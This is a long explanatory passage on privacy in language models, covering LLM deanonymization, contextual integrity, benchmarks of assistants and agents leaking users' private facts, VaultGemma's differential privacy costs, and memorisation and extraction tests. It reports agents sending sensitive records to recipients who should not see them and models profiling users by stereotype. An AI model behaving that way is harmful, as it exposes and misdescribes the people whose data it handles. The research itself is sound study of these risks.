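Llama barely beat the simple classifier on age. Country was easier partly because strong clues survived the filter, such as Brazilians writing in Portuguese. The errors followed stereotypes. Llama misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It also placed many fluent English speakers from Nigeria and Pakistan in the United States or Britain. An advertiser who profiled users this way would expose those who fit the stereotypes and misdescribe many of the others, and the second harm is closer to unfairness than to a loss of privacy.

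Enough traits together can identify a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and had a language model search the web for each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. But they also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interview transcripts that Anthropic had published, though they could not fully verify the matches.

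As in Roth's Target example, differential privacy doesn't help, because the model needs only general knowledge, such as where drivers make hook turns. Both Staab's and Lermen's groups acknowledge that a skilled investigator could make most of the same deductions, so the models mainly lower the cost. That matters because most people were protected mainly by the cost of investigating them.

### Privacy as a fitting flow of information

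One account of what goes wrong in these cases is contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, information is subject to the norms of the setting where it was shared, and moving it in a way that breaks those norms violates privacy, whether or not it was secret. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks in conversations between AI agents, gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see.

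A flow of information has five features: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as a promise of confidentiality. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a privacy violation. The Reddit user told other commuters about a junction. If a stalker uses the comment to learn which city the user lives in, the recipient and the type of information have both changed, even though the comment was public.

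### Assistants that tell the wrong person

Many assistants store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten users with an average of 147 personal facts each. They had eight models write messages on the users' behalf to people such as financial advisers and doctors. A user's income belongs in the message to the adviser, for example, but his mild hypertension does not, and the reverse is true for the doctor.

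The researchers generated five messages for each task and counted the share of facts that a model revealed at least once to someone who should not have had them. This share ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, but GPT-4o also left out more than half of the facts that recipients needed. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% after 40 tasks with five tries at each. Testing such an assistant with a single message would therefore miss almost all of its leaks.

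Agents, which act through other software such as email and calendars, have more chances to leak. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents on 936 office and personal tasks. In one, a recruiter asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent includes a background-check record it came across in the files. The share of tasks with at least one such leak ranged from 32.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, though every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks.

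These rates are far higher than an ordinary user should expect, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked data, worded the requests to invite oversharing, and did not give the agents the privacy rules. The differences between agents and between kinds of data are more informative. On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of US social security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details.

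An assistant can also give a secret away without stating it. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, had assistants answer routine requests, such as a travel coordinator's question about a hotel booking. Each assistant's memory held records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble, which the task did not require. A second model, playing the recipient, read only the request and the reply and made three guesses at the secret. Huang and colleagues subtracted the rate at which it guessed the same fact when the assistant's memory did not contain it. These are the results when the assistants had instructions to protect privacy, counting a leak if any of five replies gave the secret away:

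| Model | Reply named the secret | Recipient could infer it | Tasks done properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% | 96.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% | 94.8% |

In a typical leak, the assistant requested a small fridge to keep medication cold, when it could have asked whether the room had a fridge without giving the reason. The figures measure what a curious recipient could work out, which a busy hotel clerk might never try to do. Still, a developer who searched the replies for the word "diabetes" would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler attack that can sometimes detect that a particular memory was in the prompt even when the output never discusses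 it.

### Why the norms are hard to train in

A developer could try to teach contextual integrity by rewarding messages that share the right facts and penalising those that share the wrong ones, but someone must first decide which facts are right to share. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each pairing of fact and task as three kinds of person, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned, and kept only the pairings on which all the judgements agreed. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to catch clear violations, but a training rule would also have to settle the cases they set aside. For example, reasonable people will disagree about whether an assistant asking a landlord for more time to pay should mention that the tenant has lost her job, much as they disagree about the measure of similarity that individual fairness needs.

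*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) argues that laws and surveys do not fill the gap, because laws do not always match the norms people live by and surveys collect individual preferences rather than collective norms. The paper also objects that many attempts to build contextual integrity into software end up removing a fixed list of sensitive details, which neglects the context the theory is about. The agents in Guo's test guarded card numbers much better than preferences, as if they had learned such a list, though the test could not show why.

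Ordinary training can also make models less discreet. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can lead it to volunteer irrelevant private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. In *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of workplace agents, conveying more of the necessary content correlated with leaking more of the rest, at about 0.4. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told models to be careful about privacy, the models tended to share everything or nothing.

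The trade-off between avoiding leaks and completing tasks isn't fixed, however. In Guo's test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each leaked on fewer than half as many tasks as Kimi K3 and completed nearly as many, with all three running on the same agent software. Models can evidently get better at avoiding leaks without a formal definition, but nobody can prove a limit on how often they will fail.

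### Secrets without edges or owners

The difficulty also applies to training data. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) mainly argues that protective techniques treat a secret as a piece of data with clear boundaries and an owner, but that secrets in ordinary language are rarely like that.

Their main example is a woman, Alice, who texts her friend Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's question, which reveals the divorce to anyone who knows that custody disputes usually follow one. Deleting the whole conversation still leaves Bob's conversation with Charlie, in which Alice took no part. A secret can also stay private when many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents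 about offshore companies, for a year before they published anything.

This is a problem for differential privacy, because someone has to choose a privacy unit. Even if the unit were everything one person wrote, which would give a far stronger guarantee than VaultGemma's per-sequence unit, it would not hide Alice's divorce, because Bob wrote about it too. The guarantee weakens with each additional person who mentions the divorce, by the group privacy property. The ideal unit would be the secret itself, but then the developer would have to find every passage that hints at it, and differential privacy is attractive largely because it spares developers that kind of judgement.

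Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant for the public, and they admit that such text is hard to identify. Their remedy would protect Alice but not the driver in Melbourne, since a model could learn about hook turns from an encyclopedia. They also accept that a model trained with differential privacy is better for an individual than the same model trained without it. So their argument weakens the claim that a differentially private model "preserves privacy", but not the case for training one.

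### What differential privacy was for, and what access controls can do

A defender of differential privacy can reply that it was designed to hide any single record, not for assistants, whose messages are supposed to depend on one user's data. Suppose the definition were applied to an assistant that orders meals, with the user's stored diet as the protected unit and ε = 1. If the assistant orders a vegetarian meal for a vegetarian 90% of the time, it fails to do so 10% of the time. For a user who eats meat, it may fail to do so at most e times as often, or about 27% of the time. It would therefore order the vegetarian meal for the meat-eater at least 73% of the time, which would make it useless even though it satisfies the guarantee.

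Adding noise to the user's prompt can also leave private information exposed. Ganesh and colleagues consider a tool that replaces the name of a user's medication with the name of a similar drug. Someone who sees the altered prompt can't be sure which drug the user takes, but can still guess the illness.

Access controls suit assistants better, because an assistant cannot reveal a stored fact that it never receives. For example, before an assistant writes to a hotel, the software around it can load only the memories that the hotel may see. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a boundary like this that does not depend on which model the assistant uses, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) extends authorisation throughout a stored memory's life. A coarser version is to keep different uses apart, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with separate health products.

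Limiting what an assistant recalls can greatly reduce leaks. In *HEAMS* (2026), a test of memory systems for assistants, one system passed on 35.3% of the details it should have withheld. A rule to recall a memory only when the task needed it cut this to 16.7%, but also lowered the share of permitted details it supplied from 63.1% to 57.5%. Some leaks are still to be expected, because judging what a task needs depends on context, and a single document often mixes details the recipient should see with ones they should not, as the recruiter's files did. Access controls also do not protect people whose words are already public.

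Differential privacy, the agreed definition, therefore covers only part of what users mean by privacy. It limits how much one document in the training data can affect a model, but it doesn't prevent a patient's assistant from letting her employer guess that she is ill. Contextual integrity is a better definition for that risk, but applying it means settling disagreements about what is appropriate, the kind of dispute that was supposed to make fairness harder than privacy.

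## What differentially private training costs and what it protects

Differential privacy gives narrow but proven protection. VaultGemma is the best example for studying what developers give up to get it, because Google trained the model privately from the first step, released its weights, and described the training.

### The computation behind VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its own AI chips to reach a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each 1,024-token sequence. At each of the 100,000 steps, every chip processed 64 groups of four sequences before the weights changed. That makes room for 524,288 sequences per step, slightly more than the expected batch of 517,989, because sequences enter each batch at random and its size varies. The software pads small batches and trims large ones. According to *VaultGemma*, the padding took up less than 2% of the batch. Google's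 engineers had started with simple uniform batches but switched to random sampling. Their ε therefore avoids a mismatch that affects many published guarantees, which are calculated for randomly sampled data when the training data was actually shuffled.

The total amount of text is easy to work out:

517,989 sequences × 1,024 tokens × 100,000 steps ≈ 53 trillion tokens

The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, so VaultGemma went through it about four times. These repeat passes do not weaken the guarantee, because the privacy accounting already includes them.

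VaultGemma was trained on 53 trillion tokens, or about 53,000 for each of its billion weights, while a common rule for ordinary training is about 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, the same computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights on a trillion tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates the extra computation, since many developers train small models for much longer than the rule suggests, but the privacy guarantee clearly took up most of the computation.

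Google also made the privacy unit smaller when it shortened sequences to 1,024 tokens to free computation for the large batches it needed. A 5,000-token report is therefore split across at least five sequences, each protected separately, whereas a longer sequence could have covered the whole report as one unit.

### How capable the model is

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 1.5 billion weights. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

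| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely ending of a passage) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
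| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That is somewhat generous, because VaultGemma clearly beats GPT-2 only on trivia, ties with it on two tests and loses on the other three. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, it scores 26.5%, close to chance.

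The loss is also uneven. VaultGemma is three points behind Gemma 3 1B on questions about social situations but correctly answers fewer than a third as many trivia questions. Feldman's theory of rare examples roughly predicts this pattern. Grammar and common sense appear in billions of training sequences, so learning them depends little on any single sequence, while learning a trivia answer may depend on a handful.

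Gemma 3 1B has a newer design and training recipe than VaultGemma, which used the data and architecture of the previous generation, Gemma 2, whose smallest model has two billion weights. Nobody has published a non-private model that matches VaultGemma in everything except the clipping and the noise, so the table mixes the effect of privacy with that of a year or so of other improvements.

### What more data, computation or budget buys

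Before training VaultGemma, Google researchers worked out how the results of private training depend on the resources it uses (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*). They trained models with between 4.5 million and 778 million weights to fill in blanked-out words, adding 18 levels of noise, and fitted a function that predicts the loss from the number of weights, the number of training steps, and the noise-batch ratio.

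The noise-batch ratio is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size, and it measures the noise left in the average gradient used to update the weights. For VaultGemma it was 0.61 / 517,989, or about 1.2 in a million. The ratio is useful because developers can calculate it from the privacy accounting alone, without training a model, and see how a change in resources would affect the noise.

Suppose a developer doubles the batch. Each example now takes part twice as often, so the same ε needs a larger noise multiplier. When the batch is a tiny fraction of the dataset, the multiplier hardly has to rise, and the ratio nearly halves. When the batch is a large fraction, the multiplier has to rise almost as fast as the batch, and the ratio barely moves. With N examples and T steps, the change from one situation to the other comes at a batch of very roughly

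N × √(ε / T)

VaultGemma's dataset has about 12.7 billion sequences, so the formula gives a batch of about 57 million, more than 100 times what Google used. By this estimate, VaultGemma was limited by computation rather than data, and a developer with more computing power could have trained a better model under the same privacy guarantee. For a hospital with 10,000 records, training for 1,000 steps at ε = 2, the formula gives a batch of about 450. Computing power beyond what that batch requires would do almost nothing to improve the hospital's model.

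McKenna and colleagues found the same pattern in their predictions of the final loss. With 100 million people each contributing one sequence, and ε = 1, the predicted loss stopped improving at about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and a model with 114 million weights. Ordinary training has shown no such ceiling, even at the largest scales tried. More data or a larger privacy budget raises the ceiling. Increasing just one of data, privacy budget and computation brings smaller and smaller gains, but increasing them together keeps improving the loss.

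The best private model is also much smaller than the best ordinary one trained with the same computation, usually by a factor of at least ten. At 10²² operations, the best size is about 100 million weights with privacy and about 10 billion without. One reason is that the computation per step is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so halving the model's size allows a batch twice as large. The other is that DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the model's size, while clipping limits each example's gradient to the same maximum length regardless of model size.

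Differentially private training wastes computation when the model size and batch size are poorly chosen. McKenna and colleagues compared several ways of using 10¹⁹ operations. The model that ordinary scaling laws suggest, with 335 million weights and batches of about 1,300, did very badly at most privacy budgets. A well-chosen configuration with a fifth of the computation matched the best of the alternatives they tried.

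Weak guarantees also had a surprisingly large effect on training. At ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to weights was still closer to the one for ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training. Developers therefore can't get an ordinary model back by loosening the privacy budget.

McKenna and colleagues kept the batch at 1,024 sequences in their experiments and calculated the effect of larger batches, which may underestimate their benefit. But Google later adapted the approach to Gemma's design and predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%, even though that training run was far larger than any in the original experiments.

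McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations for optimally training a private model with a billion weights. Few organisations could assemble data from that many people. VaultGemma achieved a smaller ε by using the sequence, rather than the person, as its privacy unit, since the web supplies many billions of sequences.

### Private models and false statements

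*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that private models tend to generate false statements instead of responding "I don't know." Their low trivia scores might be acceptable if they gave that response.

They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. A second language model split the result into individual claims and checked each against the real article. The score, called FactScore, is the percentage of claims that hold up. The test used 124 articles on artificial intelligence and 231 on science, nearly all about products or topics that had no article before 2020, plus 250 randomly chosen older articles:

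| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 is the most useful comparison because it was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, though it is twice the size. The most striking result is in the science column, where VaultGemma and GPT-2 did equally well, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on the science articles and GPT-2, released in 2019, could not have.

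Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights whose training data end in 2020, on about 20,000 newer Wikipedia articles. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. Fine-tuning without privacy raised the score on the AI articles from 32.9 to 37.7. Private fine-tuning gave a score of 33.8 at ε = 16 and 31.6 at ε = 8, which is slightly below the model's score before fine-tuning. GPT-J's original training had already covered more of the background for the science articles. On those, fine-tuning without privacy raised the score from 52.1 to 56.1, and private fine-tuning raised it to about 53.5, about a third of the gain.

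The differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 on the AI articles was not statistically significant. The automatic checker also agreed only loosely with people about whether a source supported a claim. But five computer science students who rated claims from 30 of the AI articles found the same thing. In the half that had scored better, they judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims true and 43% of the private model's. The article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

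DP-SGD was arguably working as intended here. It treats a product that only two or three articles mention much like a private person whom two or three pages mention, and differential privacy is designed to stop the model from depending on those few pages. The problem is that the model may state a wrong fact instead. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning flattened GPT-J's probability distribution over the next token. More tokens were needed to make up 90% of the probability, and the number rose as the privacy budget became stricter. If an ordinary model gives the right year for a product launch a probability of 70%, a flattened one might give it 30% and share the rest among neighbouring years. Sampling from the flattened model would then usually produce a wrong year, in a sentence that sounds just as confident.

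Ramesh and colleagues showed how noise can do this with a toy model that counts which word follows which in statements about people, foods and places. They designated 2,000 of the 25,000 possible statements as true. Adding noise to the counts gave some weight to word pairs that had never occurred, and the share of false statements rose steadily with the noise. In GPT-J, the effect was confined to new material, and private fine-tuning left what the model had learned in pre-training almost unchanged.

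Privately fine-tuned models often predicted the text of the articles better than ordinary ones did, but still produced fewer true claims. Many developers report only the loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and may therefore underestimate the drawbacks of private training.

### How often a fact must recur

Ramesh and colleagues then tested how many times a private model must see a fact to learn it. They invented 30 facts of the form "the capital of X is Y", with fictional places, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. They split the facts into six groups of five, which appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 times in each pass.

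Without noise, GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared once per pass through the training data. With a little noise, at ε = 1,311, a fact had to appear somewhere between 7 and 30 times per pass; Ramesh and colleagues give both figures. At ε = 30, it had to appear 60 times. At ε = 13 or below, GPT-2 learned none of the facts, even though it saw some of them 900 times in total. A version of GPT-2 that started from random weights needed 30 appearances per pass at ε = 1,311 and learned none of the facts at any stricter budget.

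These thresholds are not a reliable guide to large models. The test used only five facts at each frequency, and the effect of a given noise multiplier also depends on the batch size. VaultGemma learned enough at ε = 2 to answer 11% of the trivia questions. The test is better evidence that noise can keep a model from learning facts that differential privacy doesn't usefully protect. Differential privacy puts no useful limit on what a model may learn from a fact that recurs 60 times in every pass, but the noise still kept GPT-2 from learning such a fact.

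### Two tests of what VaultGemma memorised

Differentially private training left VaultGemma with a good deal less knowledge, but it should also make the model repeat less of its training text. Google ran an extraction test on about a million training samples and found no memorisation, exact or approximate, in VaultGemma, but some in every ordinary Gemma model it tested. With 95% confidence, VaultGemma's true rate is therefore below about 3 in a million for text sampled in the same way.

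Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran nearly the same test in 2026 and got a very different answer, because they picked passages that a model was likely to have memorised. They took 14,460 passages from the Pile, the public dataset behind the GPT-Neo models. Each occurred at least five times there and had only one possible continuation. They also left out passages that merely repeat the same few tokens. The percentages below are the shares that each model completed:

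| Model | Exact, one attempt | Within 10% edit distance, one attempt | Exact, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 7.6 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7 | 18.2 | not given |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 13.6 | 21.2 | not given |

VaultGemma got endings exactly right 30% less often than Gemma 2, a modest reduction for a model that is supposed to be provably private. Even when the endings were 75 tokens long, it got 4.3% of them exactly right.

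The two results are compatible because the guarantee covers one sequence at a time. According to Google's *VaultGemma* announcement, the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. If a passage occurred in five training sequences and no model could guess it without seeing it, then by the group privacy formula the chance that VaultGemma would complete it is at most about 2 in a million. So any passage that VaultGemma did complete was almost certainly either in more than five sequences or guessable without seeing it.

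A passage can easily be in more sequences than it seems. Google built the training data by sampling documents from many sources, favouring the better ones. It could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources the figure was below three. A passage in five documents, each sampled three times, counts as 15 units, and the guarantee sets no limit above about 12.

Repetition matters more for private individuals than for famous passages. Suppose a woman's phone number appears on one web page, and Google sampled that page seven times. Her number then counts as seven units under the guarantee, which raises the ceiling on the chance that the model produces it from under one in a billion to about 1 in 4,000. Neither she nor anyone who downloaded the model could know which ceiling applied to her. Removing repeated sequences before private training would help, because the page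 would count as one unit again.

Diwan's result is weaker than it looks, however. Nobody outside Google can confirm that VaultGemma trained on these passages, because Google has not published the dataset, and the Pile is only a guess at its contents. The test also had no matched control, and the baseline might be high. GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of Carlini's repeated passages from the Pile. The passages and prompts were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but VaultGemma's 7.6% is close enough that an unknown share of it may be good guessing rather than memorization.

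VaultGemma certainly memorized some of its training data. In one example, it was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking code of 40 characters, and produced the second half exactly. There are more than 10²⁴ possible second halves, so the model must have seen that code many times in training. Hashes that identify common pieces of software are copied all over the web, which explains the repetition and makes this case harmless.

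Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "You can reach Alice at phone number:" and searched the web for its answers. Two of the answers matched real people. One included a council employee's full name, the council's web address and a working email address. They say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. The answer could easily be a guess, since the first name is common and the email address follows a standard format.

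Together, the tests suggest that VaultGemma protects rare text very well but protects widely repeated text only a little better than an ordinary model does. Google found no reproduced passages in its test, so if VaultGemma does reproduce 7.6% of passages like Diwan's, such passages must make up fewer than about 1 in 25,000 of Google's samples.

### Private fine-tuning on a public model

Most developers who want a private model start with one pre-trained on public data and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on their own sensitive records, which is cheaper than using DP-SGD throughout.

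Pretraining without privacy can greatly reduce the accuracy lost to private training. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) reports results on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best model trained privately from scratch was 39.4% accurate at ε = 8. A model first trained without privacy on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about the same as good models trained entirely without privacy.

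Results for language models vary more widely, depending mainly on how much the model has to learn from fine-tuning. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The privacy unit was one problem. Because the model makes several attempts at each problem, they combined the gradients from all the attempts and clipped the total once. Clipping each attempt separately would have let a single problem influence the model several times over. At ε = 8, the model kept 85–90% of the improvement from non-private training on two sets of mathematics problems, but only 45% on a set of common-sense questions, where there was more to learn. Making the noise as strong as for ε = 1 lowered the score on one of the mathematics sets by at most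 1.2 points.

The improvements were only about three points to begin with, and the model could already do the mathematics. Results were much worse at the same ε in Ramesh's experiment, where the model had to learn new facts.

The quality lost to private fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports four quality scores, each out of 1, for Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and for VaultGemma, which was also pretrained privately. At ε = 8, Gemma 2 lost between 0.03 and 0.11 compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and VaultGemma lost between 0.07 and 0.29. A developer who insists on privacy at both stages therefore starts with a weaker model and loses more quality when fine-tuning adds noise. For both models, loosening the privacy budget from ε = 3 to ε = 8 recovered at most 0.03, which fits McKenna's finding that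 even weak guarantees substantially reduce quality.

Several research groups are trying to narrow the gap by adding noise to fewer numbers. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that fine-tuning moves the weights mainly in a few directions. Their method has two stages:

1. Fine-tune the model privately for one pass, saving the weights at intervals, and find the directions in which they moved most.
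2. Start the main training. At each step, keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions, clip it, add the noise there, and convert the result back into changes to all the weights.

Both stages use some of the privacy budget. The method has the same advantage as a small model, because noise spread over a billion weights is about 1,000 times as long as noise of the same strength in 1,000 directions. Zheng and colleagues report accuracy close to that of non-private fine-tuning on their benchmarks. *DP-SelFT* (Dong, 2026), written a few months later, still describes the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial, and proposes choosing which parts of the model to train by experimenting on privately generated synthetic data. Both could be right, since easy benchmarks leave little room for a gap.

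### What private fine-tuning leaves exposed

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to calling these models "private", because differential privacy fully protects the fine-tuning records but gives the pre-training data no protection. They argue that someone who found their home address in the output of a "privacy-preserving" model would be told only that nobody had considered that data worth protecting. Text on the web is often there for a limited purpose, such as a phone number on a research paper, or because somebody else posted it. They fear that such cases would make people lose trust in differential privacy elsewhere, including in the census.

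VaultGemma's developers make the same complaint, and it has become stronger since 2022. Zhang and Mireshghallah showed that later training on harmless facts can make addresses from pre-training easier to extract. Zhao's guarantee would not rule this out, because it covers only the training problems.

Calling a privately fine-tuned model "private" is misleading, since most people would take the word to describe the whole model, not just the fine-tuning. A hospital can still have good reason to fine-tune this way, because the pre-trained model is often already public, and private fine-tuning exposes nobody on the web who was not exposed before.

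Tramèr and colleagues have two further objections. The first is that the benchmarks make the method look better than it is. In a common test, a model pre-trained on ImageNet learns CIFAR-10 privately, but every category in CIFAR-10 also exists in ImageNet, so there is hardly anything private left to learn. Sensitive data may look quite unlike the web. They quote the developers of one model trained on web images, who found it barely better than guessing on a set of medical images. Ramesh similarly found that private fine-tuning did worst on the articles that were newest to the model. The second objection is that the strongest pre-trained models are too big to run on a phone, so people have to send private data to a company's servers to use them. That has become less true as small models have improved.

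Public pre-training data may also weaken the protection of the private data. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) privately fine-tuned models pre-trained on the Pile, then ran membership inference attacks on them. At ε = 8, the attacks had an average AUC of 0.78 when the private data resembled the Pile and 0.73 when they did not, as with German text or chat messages. Marek and colleagues conclude that privacy risk rises as the two datasets become more alike, even when they don't overlap.

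Their evidence for this is shaky. The pattern varied a lot between fine-tuning methods and was reversed for one of the four. The AUCs at ε = 0.1 are also too high. Swapping a training example with an outside one changes two units, so the guarantee limits the odds of telling them apart to e^0.2, which means an AUC of at most about 0.55. Marek and colleagues report averages of 0.61 and 0.64. Either the training did not achieve its intended ε, or the attack detected some difference other than membership. The second problem would also inflate the figures at ε = 8. A simpler attack, which used the public model for comparison, stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 at ε = 0.1 and averaged 0.55 or less at ε = 8.

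### Products that use private training

The largest deployment is on phones, where Gboard, Google's keyboard app, uses small language models to suggest the next word and correct typing. According to Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, every Gboard language model in production that learns from users' data now trains with differential privacy. Through federated learning, each phone keeps its data and computes its own update to the model. Google then combines the updates from many phones and adds the noise. Xu, in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, dates the first trial of this approach to 2017 and its formal privacy guarantees to 2022.

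Gboard's privacy unit is the user, so the guarantee covers everything that one person types. This guarantee is much stronger than VaultGemma's, and it is possible because the data on each phone can be attributed to a user. It also covers sequences that one user repeats, since a phone number she types 50 times still belongs to one unit. If 50 of her friends type the same number, however, it is spread across 50 units. Ganesh and Charles (2025) note in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that most research still protects single examples.

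Gboard's models also start from public data. Google first trained them on web text, and more recently on synthetic conversations, which it produces partly by having a large language model rewrite articles as phone messages. Before any private training, synthetic text raised next-word prediction accuracy by 22.8% over web text. Xu and Zhang say private training on real typing still improves the models significantly.

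Google has extended some of this benefit to models too large to train on phones. It privately trains a small model on users' phones and uses it to select the synthetic examples that look most like real typing. The larger model behind Gboard's proofreading feature then learns mainly from those examples and never trains on anybody's messages. By the post-processing property, the small model's privacy guarantee also covers whatever the larger model learns from this selection.

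Google offers other companies the software it used for VaultGemma. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announced version 1.0 of the library, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for fine-tuning Gemma models on a company's own records. The procedure is designed to protect against extraction of the fine-tuning data, so calling the resulting model private would overstate the protection. It is unclear how many companies use these tools, because public figures are hard to find.

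Apple says that it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. It avoids most of the drawbacks of differentially private training by using differential privacy to learn about overall trends in how people use its products. Counting is far easier to do privately than training, because the noise affects a few totals instead of a billion weights.

Private pre-training has not spread in the same way. No developer appears to have released a larger language model trained privately from scratch since VaultGemma, and researchers who needed such a model were still using VaultGemma in September and November 2026.

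## Experiments on private training and smaller groups

Private training hurt VaultGemma's performance far more on trivia than on common sense, and the harm may be just as uneven across people. Feldman's theory of rare examples and the arithmetic of gradient clipping both suggest that performance will drop most for small groups. Researchers have tested this mainly on classifiers, where they can count the errors for each group, and much less on models that generate text or images.

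### The first measurements

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained classifiers on data that deliberately underrepresented one group. One network learned to tell men from women using 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones. Private training lowered its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. The size of this result is less reliable than its direction, because the test set had the same mix. Only about 83 of its 5,000 faces were darker-skinned, so each mistake changed that group's accuracy by more than a percentage point.

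Another experiment trained models to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. At ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, the private models classified the standard tweets almost perfectly but were much less accurate than the ordinary model on the African-American ones. This is weaker evidence about dialect than it seems, because private training was so slow that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov simplified the task. They attached one of four special emojis to 90% of the tweets, chosen by each tweet's sentiment and dialect, so a model could get most answers right by learning what the emojis meant. The two emojis for African-American English appeared in only about 450 tweets each. The private models had trouble learning them, and might have had the same trouble with any rare signal.

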